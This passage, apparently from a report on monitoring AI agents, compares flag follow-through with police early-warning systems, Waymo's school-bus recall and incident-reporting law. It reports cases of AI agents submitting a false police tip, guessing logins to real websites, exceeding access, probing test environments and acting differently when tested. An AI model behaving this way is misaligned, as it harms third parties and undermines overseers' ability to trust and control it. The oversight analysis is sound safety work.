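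The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo's own monitoring found it. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. None of the cars hit anyone.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo's cars on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single incident, a media report of a Waymo car in Atlanta that drove around a bus while children were getting off. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that other similar incidents were very likely. Because every car ran the same software and the fleet drove so much, one incident was enough to justify asking questions, and the agency did not wait for more.

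Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. By then, people had begun to dispute what should be done in the meantime. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so and whether it planned a recall.

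NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a formal demand sent on 3 December, asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what had caused each incident, and which company procedures could lead it to ground the fleet. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

Two days later Waymo announced a voluntary recall but refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the fix was sufficient. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles.

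The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. This incident seems to have had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had fixed, so even a perfect repair of the original fault might not have prevented it. The board opened its own investigation that month, though it can only make recommendations.

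On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. It also notes that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

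The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If 40 incidents happened before the fix and 60 after it, for example, the rate would have fallen from about 20 a month to about five. Measuring how much safer the cars had become would require the number of times they encountered stopped buses, which NHTSA had requested.

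Still, Waymo could have used a middle step of the ladder by keeping its cars away from schools at the busiest times until it had tested the fix on enough buses. It took similar steps for two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA recall notices, Waymo tightened its weather limits while its cars were at risk of driving into floodwater, and restricted freeway driving while they were at risk of entering closed construction zones. In both cases the rest of the service could continue while engineers worked on a repair.

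### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report AI incidents, but neither makes a pattern of minor incidents reportable in itself.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

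The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The code also asks the provider to include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Under the code, minor incidents therefore become relevant to the regulator once a serious one has happened.

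Article 73 of the Act imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, who generally have 15 days to comply. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so providers need to check which date applies to them.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes.

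The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Repeated small deceptions could help prove that the risk had risen, but repeated cases of agents exceeding their permissions would not qualify without deception. The largest developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries might include a worrying pattern if the developer had noticed it and thought it serious enough.

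An insurance company that only uses a model built by another company has no reporting duty under SB 53. If its claims agent exceeds its authorized access every week without hurting anyone, the insurer probably has no duty under either law to tell a regulator, and the model's developer may never learn of it unless the insurer chooses to report it.

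## Why flags go unanswered, and how to prevent it

A flag prevents nothing unless somebody reads it, decides what it means and acts in time. This follow-through is where many police systems failed, and its effect on results is easy to underrate. In the earlier example, a rule flags 60 of the 100 deployments that are heading for a serious failure. Suppose that 90 percent of those flags reach a person with the authority to act, that reviewers recognise 80 percent of the ones they receive, and that teams carry out the response in time in 75 percent of cases:

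60 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 32.4

The operator responds in time to about 32 of the 100. If every flag reached the right person and every response was on time, the number would rise to 48. To reach 48 by improving only the rule, the operator would have to raise the rule's recall from 60 to 89 percent, which is likely to be much harder.

### Systems that never start

In 2014 Janeé Harteau, then Minneapolis police chief, asked the U.S. Justice Department to examine how her force was run. The resulting report recommended a computer system for identifying troubled officers early. *Early warning system to weed out troublesome Minneapolis officers* (Star Tribune, 2020) reports that five years later the programme had never really got going. It had gone through three lieutenants, and the department had not hired the civilian supervisor it had planned. *Minneapolis to launch early warning system to identify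 potentially problematic officers* (Jany) adds that the department could not settle on a company to build the system. Harteau resigned in 2017, and her former deputy, Kris Arneson, said that some initiatives always lapse when the chief changes.

The technology does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Ron Huberman, whose company was negotiating to build a new system for the city, told the Star Tribune that a launch typically takes three to nine months. He may have had an incentive to give a short estimate, but even if the launch had taken three times as long as his upper figure, Minneapolis would have had a system by 2018.

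The department announced another attempt in June 2020, about two weeks after one of its officers, Derek Chauvin, killed George Floyd. Chauvin had drawn more than 15 conduct complaints, and the department closed almost all of them without discipline. A working system might still have missed him. Arneson pointed out that the system was not designed to look back at old records, and Chauvin's last complaint was from 2015.

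Chicago built a system but barely used it. The University of Chicago Crime Lab began work on the Officer Support System in 2016, and a federal court order has required the police department to create such a system since 2019. Testing started in one police district in September 2020. WTTW News reported that the department could have extended the system to the whole city in May 2021. In April 2024 it was still running in only one district, partly because the department's leaders had transferred the staff who ran it to patrol. By then, Chicago's records had provided some of the best evidence on how to choose which officers to flag, but most of the department's commanders had no system that used it.

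In both cities, the system depended on a few people whom the department could reassign or fail to replace. An AI company can easily do the same with the engineers who maintain its monitors when a product launch is running late. The monitors may keep raising flags without them, so the loss is hard to see from outside. An auditor should ask how many people are assigned to handle flags and how many of them spent the past month on other work.

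### Complaints that commanders never saw

On 21 March 2024, five plainclothes Chicago officers stopped a driver, Dexter Reed, reportedly for not wearing a seat belt. Investigators said that Reed shot and wounded an officer, and that four officers then fired 96 shots in 41 seconds. Reed died. WTTW News obtained records showing that the five officers had together received at least 36 complaints alleging improper traffic stops in 2023 and 2024. Three concerned stops in the same police district less than a month before the shooting.

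The records came from the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, the city agency that investigates police misconduct. The agency had no way to warn commanders that complaints were accumulating, because its job is to investigate officers, not to help supervisors manage them. Police superintendent Larry Snelling said the department had recently created a dashboard to show officers with multiple complaints. After Reed's death, Snelling reminded senior staff that they had to check it regularly. WTTW News found no evidence that the department's leaders had known about the 36 complaints.

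Acting on them might not have prevented the shooting, since they were about stops and Reed reportedly fired first. But the shooting began with the same kind of stop. The complaints agency doubted that the officers could have seen a seat belt violation through Reed's darkly tinted windows. If commanders had looked at the team's stops in early March, they would have had reason to ask whether the team should keep making them.

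An operator of AI agents can have the same gap between departments. Suppose customers complain to support staff that an agent has changed their account settings. The staff apologise, restore the settings and close each case, while the safety team looks only at alerts from its own monitor, so nobody counts the complaints. Support staff need to enter them in the shared incident record, and the resulting flag should go to a particular person rather than just appear on a dashboard. An auditor can test this by sending a realistic complaint to the company's public address and checking whether it reaches the record.

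### Flags that nobody takes seriously

On paper, New Orleans followed up on flags unusually thoroughly, with a four-day class and then evaluations every two weeks for six months. Yet officers there came to call a flag a "badge of honor". A threshold that isn't adjusted for exposure encourages this attitude because it flags many officers simply for being busy. Giving all flagged officers the same class probably made it worse, since an officer could reasonably conclude that nobody had looked at their particular record.

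A team might boast that its agent gets flagged because it does the hardest work in the company, and sometimes the team will be right. The safety team can settle the matter by showing how many incidents a typical agent would have had on the same tasks, which is more persuasive than insisting that every flag is serious.

Supervisors also need to know what to do with a flag. Worden and colleagues interviewed police staff and linked untrained supervisors to a broader failure to make early intervention an ordinary part of the department's work that survives a change of chief.

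Staff who respond to alerts about AI agents need training in judgement as well as in the software. People who respond to security alerts usually look for an intruder, so OpenAI's on-call staff may have been reassured on 27 June when they traced the alert to the company's own agents. An operator could train staff by giving them logs from past incidents, cut off at the moment of the alert, and asking whether they would suspend the agent.

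### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby. The website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

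| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submits the tip, which ends up marked as spam and never reaches detectives | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The dates of discovery and notification come from the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the day it shared the finding. Bot Mutiny notes that the two sides met that day. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

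Most of the delay came before anybody at Anthropic knew about the tip. Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes in *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, a Ukrainian news report, that the company found this and its other new cases in a review of model activity begun in July. There is no sign that a monitor raised a flag, so nobody seems to have ignored one. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the agent's actions with those instructions could easily have missed the problem.

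Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But it could have followed up nine days sooner, on 28 September, by warning them that a false tip might be in their records and sending the details later. The wait did no harm because the tip had been marked as spam. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist.

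Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure. Anthropic is also changing its training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

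Turning off internet access is the strongest of these measures because it works even when nobody notices a fault. Anthropic also built a tool that blocked all the disclosed actions in a test, but this is weaker evidence because the company already knew what the tool had to catch. Before restoring access, Anthropic could test the tool more convincingly on cases its builders had never seen, with a pass mark set in advance.

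### Other warnings about agents

OpenAI had better warnings before the Hugging Face incident than Anthropic had in the Philadelphia case. OpenAI staff had seen some of the signs, and so had the wiki moderator who was deleting what OpenAI's agents wrote. Someone like the moderator may have nobody to complain to if an agent does not identify its operator.

In May 2026, during a security test, Google's Gemini model guessed login details to get into the websites of three real companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge, Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. That may be a good reason to rate the incidents as less severe, but other developers could have used the information to check their own tests.

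Preparing for outside review can also expose a gap. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

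### Why a team leaves its own flags alone

A team that depends on an agent has an incentive to doubt flags raised about it. In the earlier cost example, a serious failure cost $200,000, a review $500 and a suspension $50,000. Suppose the team pays for the response from its own budget but bears only a tenth of the loss from a failure, or $20,000, because the rest falls on customers and other departments.

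| Response | Worth it for everyone affected | Worth it for the team alone |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Above a 0.83 percent chance of failure | Above 8.3 percent |
| Suspension | Above 27.8 percent | Never |

Even if failure were certain, suspension would cost the team $50,000 and save it only $18,000, which is 90 percent of its share of the loss. This can affect the decisions of even an honest team if its members give the deadline they can see more weight than harm that may never happen to somebody else. The company can remove part of the problem by paying for lost work from a central budget whenever the safety team orders a suspension.

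This does not help when the whole company has the same interest. If customers pay for the agent, suspending it costs the company revenue, which also pays the safety team's salaries. Somebody with less to lose, such as a board member or an outside assessor, needs to make the decision.

Repeated false alarms make reviewers less vigilant, even when they have no financial motive to ignore flags. At a precision of 10.8 percent, a reviewer who handles 20 flags has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing only false alarms (0.892^20 = 0.10). In a company with ten such reviewers, on average one will have experience that suggests the rule is useless.

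The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called a related process the normalization of deviance. Engineers had found damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, the damage gradually came to seem acceptable. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for more than six weeks before the alert on 27 June, which may have made the message board seem less alarming than it would have on the first day.

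A reviewer can guard against this by writing down, when first dismissing a flag, what would make a later one serious. For example, the reviewer might accept notes in which agents ask for missing files, but write that a note containing a password should stop the run. The next reviewer then has a fixed standard instead of a general feeling that agents always do this.

### Giving each flag an owner and a deadline

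Each flag needs one named owner, who stays responsible for it until it is closed or someone else accepts it in writing. A shared inbox is not enough. The owner also needs a deputy. Given the effects of staff changes in Minneapolis and Chicago, the operator should treat a vacant post as a fault in the monitoring system. An auditor can check this arrangement in an afternoon by picking ten open flags and calling the people listed.

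If the deadline passes without a review, software should automatically restrict the agent, for instance by requiring human approval for payments and deletions. The team would otherwise benefit from a slow review, and the restriction gives them a reason to chase the reviewer.

Anthropic already restricts first and reviews later for one kind of behaviour. In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

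Automatic restrictions can also cause problems. If a broken monitor raises 300 false flags at once, 300 deployments may need human approval the next day, which is more than the approvers can handle. A duty manager should therefore be able to postpone a deadline once, giving a reason. The operator has to count the postponements, because granting them routinely would in effect abolish the deadline.

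Reviewers may also be tempted to dismiss flags just to meet a deadline. The operator can discourage this by requiring a written reason that covers what the agent did, why it was harmless and what evidence supports that view. A second reader can't check a reason like "known issue". When Waymo refused to suspend its cars around schools, it cited its confidence in a software fix, which regulators could then compare with the incidents that followed.

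When a deployment gets a third flag for the same type of incident within, say, 90 days, someone who didn't review the earlier flags should review it, and should read the logs before seeing the reasons for the earlier decisions. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly clears 20 percent of correct flags. If three reviewers judged independently, the chance that all three would mistakenly clear a correct flag would be 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one reviewer handles all three flags and repeats the first decision, the chance stays at 20 percent. Reviewers at the same company will share some assumptions, so the real figure for three different people probably lies between the two.

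### Planting test flags

The safety team could measure follow-through most directly by planting flags whose correct response is known. It could copy the log of an old incident, change the names and dates, and insert the copy among the real flags. The team would then record how long the reviewer took to open the planted flag, whether the reviewer recognised the fault, and whether the right restriction followed. Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

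Some of the planted flags should arrive at night and at weekends, since agents work at all hours. Some should also be harmless, or reviewers could score perfectly by upholding every flag. To avoid interrupting useful work, the test should run on a copy of a deployment, or the organisers should step in just before a live agent stops. The operator also has to keep planted incidents out of the deployment's record.

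A reviewer may mistake a real emergency for a test. Reviewers should treat every flag as real until the organisers say otherwise, and nobody should lose a bonus over one wrong answer.

Small samples make the success rate in these tests imprecise. If reviewers handle 18 of 20 planted flags correctly, the rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. With 54 of 60 correct, the interval narrows to about 79 to 96 percent. An operator that plants five flags a month should judge the results over a year, but it should investigate any single failure immediately.

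### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs figures for each stage, from the monitor's coverage to the repair. The invented report below covers one month at a company with 400 deployments.

| Measure | October |
|---|---|
| Deployments whose logs reached the monitor | 388 of 400 |
| Flags left over from September | 5 |
| New flags | 46 |
| New flags reviewed by the deadline | 38 of 46 |
| Median time to first review | 5 hours |
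| Longest time to first review | 19 days |
| Missed deadlines that led to automatic restriction | 6 of 8 |
| Flags upheld | 13 |
| Flags dismissed | 31 |
| Flags still open at the end of the month | 7 |
| Dismissals with a reason that a second reader could check | 27 of 31 |
| Dismissals overturned in a random sample | 2 of 10 |
| Third or later dismissals reviewed by a different person | 1 of 4 |
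| Repairs due in October that teams finished | 9 of 13 |
| Finished repairs that somebody then tested | 5 of 9 |
| Planted flags handled correctly and on time | 4 of 6 |
| Longest delay between an incident and its discovery | 41 days |
| Longest delay between discovery and telling outsiders affected | 3 days |

Reviewers met the deadline for 83 percent of flags and usually answered within five hours. An auditor should be more interested in the two missed deadlines that did not lead to a restriction, because the restriction was supposed to be automatic. The 12 deployments outside the monitor's coverage are also a concern, since nothing they did could have raised a flag.

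The overturned dismissals suggest that about six of the 31 were wrong, although a sample of ten leaves wide uncertainty. Three of the four repeated dismissals went back to the same reviewer, so the auditor should read those logs first. If the company rewards reviewers for quick answers, the median time may fall to one hour while more dismissals are wrong, so speed has to be considered alongside these figures.

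The auditor should also ask for the same figures by team. If reviewers dismiss 95 percent of one team's flags but 65 percent of similar teams' flags, that team may have a noisy monitor or a lenient reviewer. The auditor should be able to tell which by reading a sample of the team's logs.

Someone outside the company should also check its report. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, said after the Philadelphia disclosure that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny. Transluce does this kind of work, so it could benefit from that conclusion, but Anthropic found the January incident while preparing transcripts for METR, which supports his point.

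Finally, an auditor should trace each incident that came to light during the month, including those that outsiders found, to see whether there was a flag, who received it and what that person did. For the Philadelphia tip, the auditor would find that nobody at Anthropic knew of it for 72 days and that the police didn't know for another nine. A report compiled only from flags would probably have left the tip out.

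## Testing whether flagging and intervening reduces harm

An operator can respond to every flag on time and still prevent no harm, because the response may not work. Comparing each flagged deployment's incidents before and after the response is a poor test of this, since it makes almost any response look effective.

If 1,000 equally reliable deployments each average one incident a month, about 80 of them will have three or more in March by chance. A rule that flags deployments at three incidents a month will flag those 80, which will average 3.3 incidents in March. In April they will average one, like the others, so their incidents will fall by 70 percent without any intervention.

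Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When a rule picks units for an extreme result, it picks many that were partly unlucky, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. If the operator had sent the 80 teams on a course at the end of March, it would probably have credited the course with the improvement.

### Before-and-after results in police departments

The New Orleans programme seemed to succeed, even though officers there treated being flagged as a badge of honor. The evaluation covered 27 officers who had taken the four-day class. They drew 100 complaints in the two years before the class and 34 in the two years after.

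There was no comparison group, so regression to the mean could explain most of that fall. If the class did nothing, each officer's true average might have been 34 ÷ 27, or 1.26 complaints in two years. If the department had picked 27 officers with that average because they had three or more complaints, they would have had about 91 complaints beforehand, which is close to the actual 100. This is only a rough check, because the department also selected officers on other grounds, and it doesn't prove that the class failed.

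Worden and colleagues add that officers make fewer stops and arrests as they gain experience, so complaints against them tend to fall anyway, and that New Orleans adopted other reforms at around the same time, which could also have reduced complaints. The evaluation also left out 47 of the 74 officers who had taken the class, because they had resigned, lost their jobs or lacked four years of data. If the worst officers were among those who left, the results for the remaining 27 would make the class look more effective than it was.

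Other uncontrolled studies report similar falls. Russek and Fitzpatrick list reductions in complaints of 67 percent in Minneapolis, 71.1 percent among 44 Australian officers and 72.5 percent among 526 officers in New Zealand. All are close to the 70 percent that luck alone produces in the example. Real officers differ, so luck may account for less of the fall, but these studies can't separate luck from a real effect.

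Studies of whole departments avoid much of this problem because they don't select officers with bad records. Russek and Fitzpatrick mention a study of 94 agencies that had adopted an EIS, which found no significant change in complaints about force. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* found no significant fall in problem behaviour in Phoenix. However, flagged officers are a small part of any force. In Chicago the riskiest 5 percent accounted for about 22 percent of on-duty misconduct, so even halving their misconduct would lower the department's total by only about 11 percent.

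### Studies with a comparison group

A better study compares flagged officers with similar officers who received no intervention. Worden, Kim and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *Intervention With Problem Officers* for the four-day course in a north-eastern department where arrests fell more among the trainees. They matched 118 trainees with 118 other officers by sex, race, academy class and number of earlier complaints. Since both groups started with similar records, their complaints should have fallen by similar amounts through luck alone.

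Complaints and uses of force fell after the course, but they fell about as much among the matched officers, so the course had no visible benefit.

The study was not randomised, so the department may have had a reason to send one officer on the course and not another with the same number of complaints. If it chose officers whose behaviour was getting worse, that could have hidden a real benefit. Still, the study is much stronger evidence than the New Orleans figures.

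Worden and his co-authors later made the same kind of comparison in three more agencies, in a report the Justice Department released in November 2025. The table shows complaints per officer per year for the two years before the flag and the two years after it. In Chester, some flagged officers received only a supervisor's review, so the researchers analysed them separately.

| Agency and response | Officers in each group | Flagged officers, before and after | Matched officers, before and after |
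|---|---|---|---|
| Oriskany, intervention | 19 | 1.6, then 0.7 | 1.1, then 0.5 |
| Potsdam, intervention | 11 | 2.01, then 0.83 | 1.64, then 1.30 |
| Chester, intervention | 19 | 0.95, then 0.51 | 0.52, then 0.48 |
| Chester, review only | 28 | 0.93, then 1.17 | 0.57, then 0.56 |

Complaints against officers who had an intervention fell by more than complaints against their matches in all three agencies, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The flagged officers also started with more complaints in all three agencies, so their complaints could have fallen further by chance alone. For uses of force, only Potsdam's flagged officers improved more than their matches. Worden and colleagues concluded that the interventions had no effect or, as perhaps in Potsdam, a very small one.

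These groups are too small to show conclusively whether intervening reduced complaints. Potsdam's rates amount to about 18 complaints against the flagged officers in the two years afterwards and 29 against the matched officers. The difference is large, but a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in seven if both groups had the same true rate.

Suppose officers average one complaint a year and an intervention cuts complaints by a quarter. A two-year study with 19 officers in each group would have about a 21 percent chance of finding a significant difference. With 118 in each group, the chance would be about 83 percent. Both figures assume that complaints are independent, and clustering would lower them. The 2013 study is therefore fairly good evidence against a benefit of that size, while the three-agency comparison is compatible with the intervention being useful, useless or slightly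 harmful.

An average can also hide an effect. A class on managing anger may help an officer who loses his temper but not one who has a drinking problem, so a study that pools them will find little average effect.

### Police training that changed behaviour

There is better evidence that training can change how officers behave, although it does not come from flagged officers. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a 16-hour course with 2,070 Chicago officers. The course taught officers to look for more than one explanation of what they were seeing. In one exercise, they described an encounter as a camera would record it, leaving out interpretations such as disrespect. They also practised in simulators and then explained their decisions.

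J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, compares 1,059 officers in a training group with 1,011 who took other courses. Over the next four months, the training group used non-lethal force about 29 times per 1,000 officers a month, 23 percent less than the other group's 38. Arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct were also 23 percent lower in the training group, but overall activity was not.

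The result for force is less certain than the one for arrests. J-PAL's chart marks it as significant at the 10 percent level, a looser threshold than the usual 5 percent. Dube and colleagues found no significant effect on complaints, and the effect on force was no longer significant after the first four months. Only 20 incidents of lethal force occurred in a year, too few to show whether training reduced them.

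The trial accepted almost any active officer with two years' service, so it cannot show whether flagging officers adds any benefit. Stoddard and colleagues calculated that aiming training at high-risk officers would have large benefits, but they assumed that training reduces misconduct by 20 percent, citing this trial. If that reduction held for all officers, training 100 officers from Chicago's riskiest 5 percent would prevent about 1.6 cases in two years, compared with 0.4 for 100 officers chosen at random. But flagged officers might respond more or less than average.

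*Promoting Officer Integrity Through Early Engagements and Procedural Justice* (Owens, Weisburd and colleagues, 2016) describes a Seattle trial that came closer to testing an EIS. The researchers gave officers a risk score based mainly on where and when they worked, then randomly chose which high-scoring officers would meet a sergeant. The sergeant asked each officer to talk through a recent, fairly ordinary encounter. Over the next six weeks, officers who had the meeting were less than half as likely to be involved in a use of force. Complaints did not change.

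CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's guide to research on criminal justice programmes, nevertheless rates the Seattle programme "No Effects". It reports that the fall in arrests was significant after one week, but that after six weeks only the use of force differed significantly. The rating seems harsh, since force is one of the outcomes an EIS most needs to reduce. But testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, and six weeks is a short time to count something as uncommon as the use of force.

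### Peer feedback for doctors

Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a similar system for doctors, the Patient Advocacy Reporting System, which Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues describe. Each doctor gets a risk score based on four years of patients' complaints, with recent ones counting more. A trained colleague visits the doctors with the highest scores, generally the top 3 to 8 percent, and shows them the complaints and how they compare with their peers. The conversation is confidential and carries no penalty. If two or three rounds of visits make no difference, a senior doctor draws up a plan with the doctor concerned. Discipline is the last step and is rare.

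Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *PARS Process* reports that more than 300 hospitals and medical groups use this system or a related one. Pichert and colleagues found that of 124 high-risk doctors at Sanford Health, a large American hospital system, 60 percent improved, 33 percent had not yet improved and 7 percent left.

*An Effective Program to Reduce Malpractice Claims and Payments*, by Doub, Hickson and colleagues, reports more striking results from an orthopaedic practice. Scores improved for 38 of 42 high-risk clinicians, and the cost of malpractice claims against the group fell 83 percent, from $95,592 to $16,368 per clinician.

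Neither study had an untreated group of high-risk doctors, so some of the improvement is probably regression to the mean. The orthopaedic study also compared each clinician's total claims before and after the first conversation, and those periods may have differed in length. Costs fell by 87 percent across the whole practice, which suggests that something other than the conversations contributed. The state had limited malpractice damages in 2011, although the researchers adjusted the practice-wide figure for that. They acknowledge that the link is "not necessarily causal". Six of them worked for Vanderbilt, which charges for the programme.

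Randomised trials give some support to peer feedback. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviews seven trials in which researchers told doctors how they compared with their peers, and four found an improvement. Those trials concerned prescribing and ordering laboratory tests, habits that a doctor can change more easily than a bad manner with patients.

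### Why agents are easier to test

An operator can replay a flagged task with and without a repair, as it would when searching for a fault's cause. A police department can't do this with a traffic stop. But replays can show only that the repair fixed one task. To find out whether the whole process of flagging and responding reduces incidents, the operator needs a randomised trial. It could make two copies of each flagged deployment, apply the response to one, and randomly assign incoming tasks between them. The copies would then differ only in the response, whereas even well-matched police officers differ in unrecorded ways.

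Such a trial can be quick. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a response that halves incidents, the operator needs about 47 incidents in the untreated group. At one incident per 1,000 tasks, that means 47,000 tasks in each group. A hundred pairs of copies, each copy doing 500 tasks a month, would complete that many in about a month.

Severe flags should get the full response immediately and stay out of the trial, because nobody should leave a dangerous agent running for the sake of an experiment. For milder flags, the operator can compare two reasonable responses, such as a review of the logs against a review plus tighter permissions. If the operator has too few reviewers anyway, it can choose at random which flags they read first.

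The operator can also test the threshold for flagging. Suppose it has 400 deployments on cumulative sum charts and isn't sure whether the limit should be 4 or 6. It could randomly assign 200 to each limit and compare total incidents, completed tasks and hours of review. The comparison has to include all 200 deployments in each group, whether or not they were flagged. Deployments flagged at 6 have worse records than those flagged at 4, so a comparison of only the flagged ones would mostly reflect which deployments each limit selects rather than how much the reviews helped.

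Repairs can spread from the treated group to the untreated one. If reviewers find a broken tool in a treated deployment, they should fix it everywhere. This makes the response look less useful than it is, because the untreated group benefits too, so the operator should record every repair it extends to that group. Dube and colleagues faced a similar problem because trained officers worked alongside untrained ones.

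### What remains difficult

Serious failures are so rare that most trials would record too few to show whether flagging and intervening prevents them. In the earlier example, 1 percent of 10,000 deployments will fail within a year, and the operator responds in time to about 32 of every 100 that are heading for failure. If every response works and the operator uses the system on a random half of the deployments, it should expect 34 failures in that half and 50 in the other. Even a year-long trial of this size would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

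Most operators will therefore have to measure something more common, such as moderately severe incidents, although a response can reduce those without reducing the serious ones. A team might also only stop its agent from triggering the monitor, without changing the behavior the monitor was meant to detect. It is safer to measure results with a monitor that wasn't used to raise the flags, or to have people read a random sample of logs.

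A developer may also update the model during a trial. This would invalidate a before-and-after comparison, but a randomised comparison stays valid as long as both groups get the update on the same day. Even then, the result may not apply to the new model. Findings about a process, such as whether an outside reviewer catches more problems than the agent's own team, should stay valid longer than findings about a particular repair.

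An agent may behave well in a replay because it recognises a test. The operator can check for this by replaying tasks with the unrepaired agent to see whether the fault recurs. If that agent showed the fault in 5 percent of comparable live tasks but in none of 100 replays, something about the replay has changed its behaviour, since chance alone would produce that result less than 1 percent of the time. A clean replay of the repaired version would then be very little evidence that the repair worked. Trials on live work mostly avoid this problem because both groups are doing real tasks.

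### Auditing the deployments that nobody flagged

A trial that includes only flagged deployments gives no information about the dangerous ones that the flagging rule missed. To estimate how many it missed, the operator has to examine a random sample of unflagged deployments.

Suppose auditors pick 300 unflagged deployments at random and find no serious problem in any of them. The rule of thumb for clean records gives a 95 percent upper limit of 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent, on the share of unflagged deployments with a serious problem. If that share were 1 percent, a random sample of 300 would contain no serious problems only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049).

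Even a one percent limit allows for about 94 hidden problems among the 9,445 unflagged deployments in the example with 10,000 deployments. If reviewers found 60 problems among the flagged deployments, the rule's recall could be as low as 60 ÷ 154, or 39 percent. The rule actually missed 40 cases in that example, and an audit of 300 unflagged deployments would find none of them 28 percent of the time.

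If the auditors find two problems in 300 unflagged deployments, the best estimate for all the unflagged deployments is about 63 problems, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 225. An operator should therefore combine the results of successive audits, as long as the rule and the models have not changed much.

These limits also assume that auditors notice every serious problem. If they notice only 80 percent, a clean audit of 300 gives an upper limit of 1.25 percent. Mixing in some flagged deployments without identifying them keeps auditors from expecting to find nothing and shows how often they miss a known problem.

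At $500 each, 300 audits would cost $150,000, more than half the cost of reviewing all 555 flags. Doing 75 a quarter for a year would make the expense easier to bear and give an earlier warning if the rule is missing many problems.

### A minimum evaluation plan

An operator with a few hundred deployments could manage the following:

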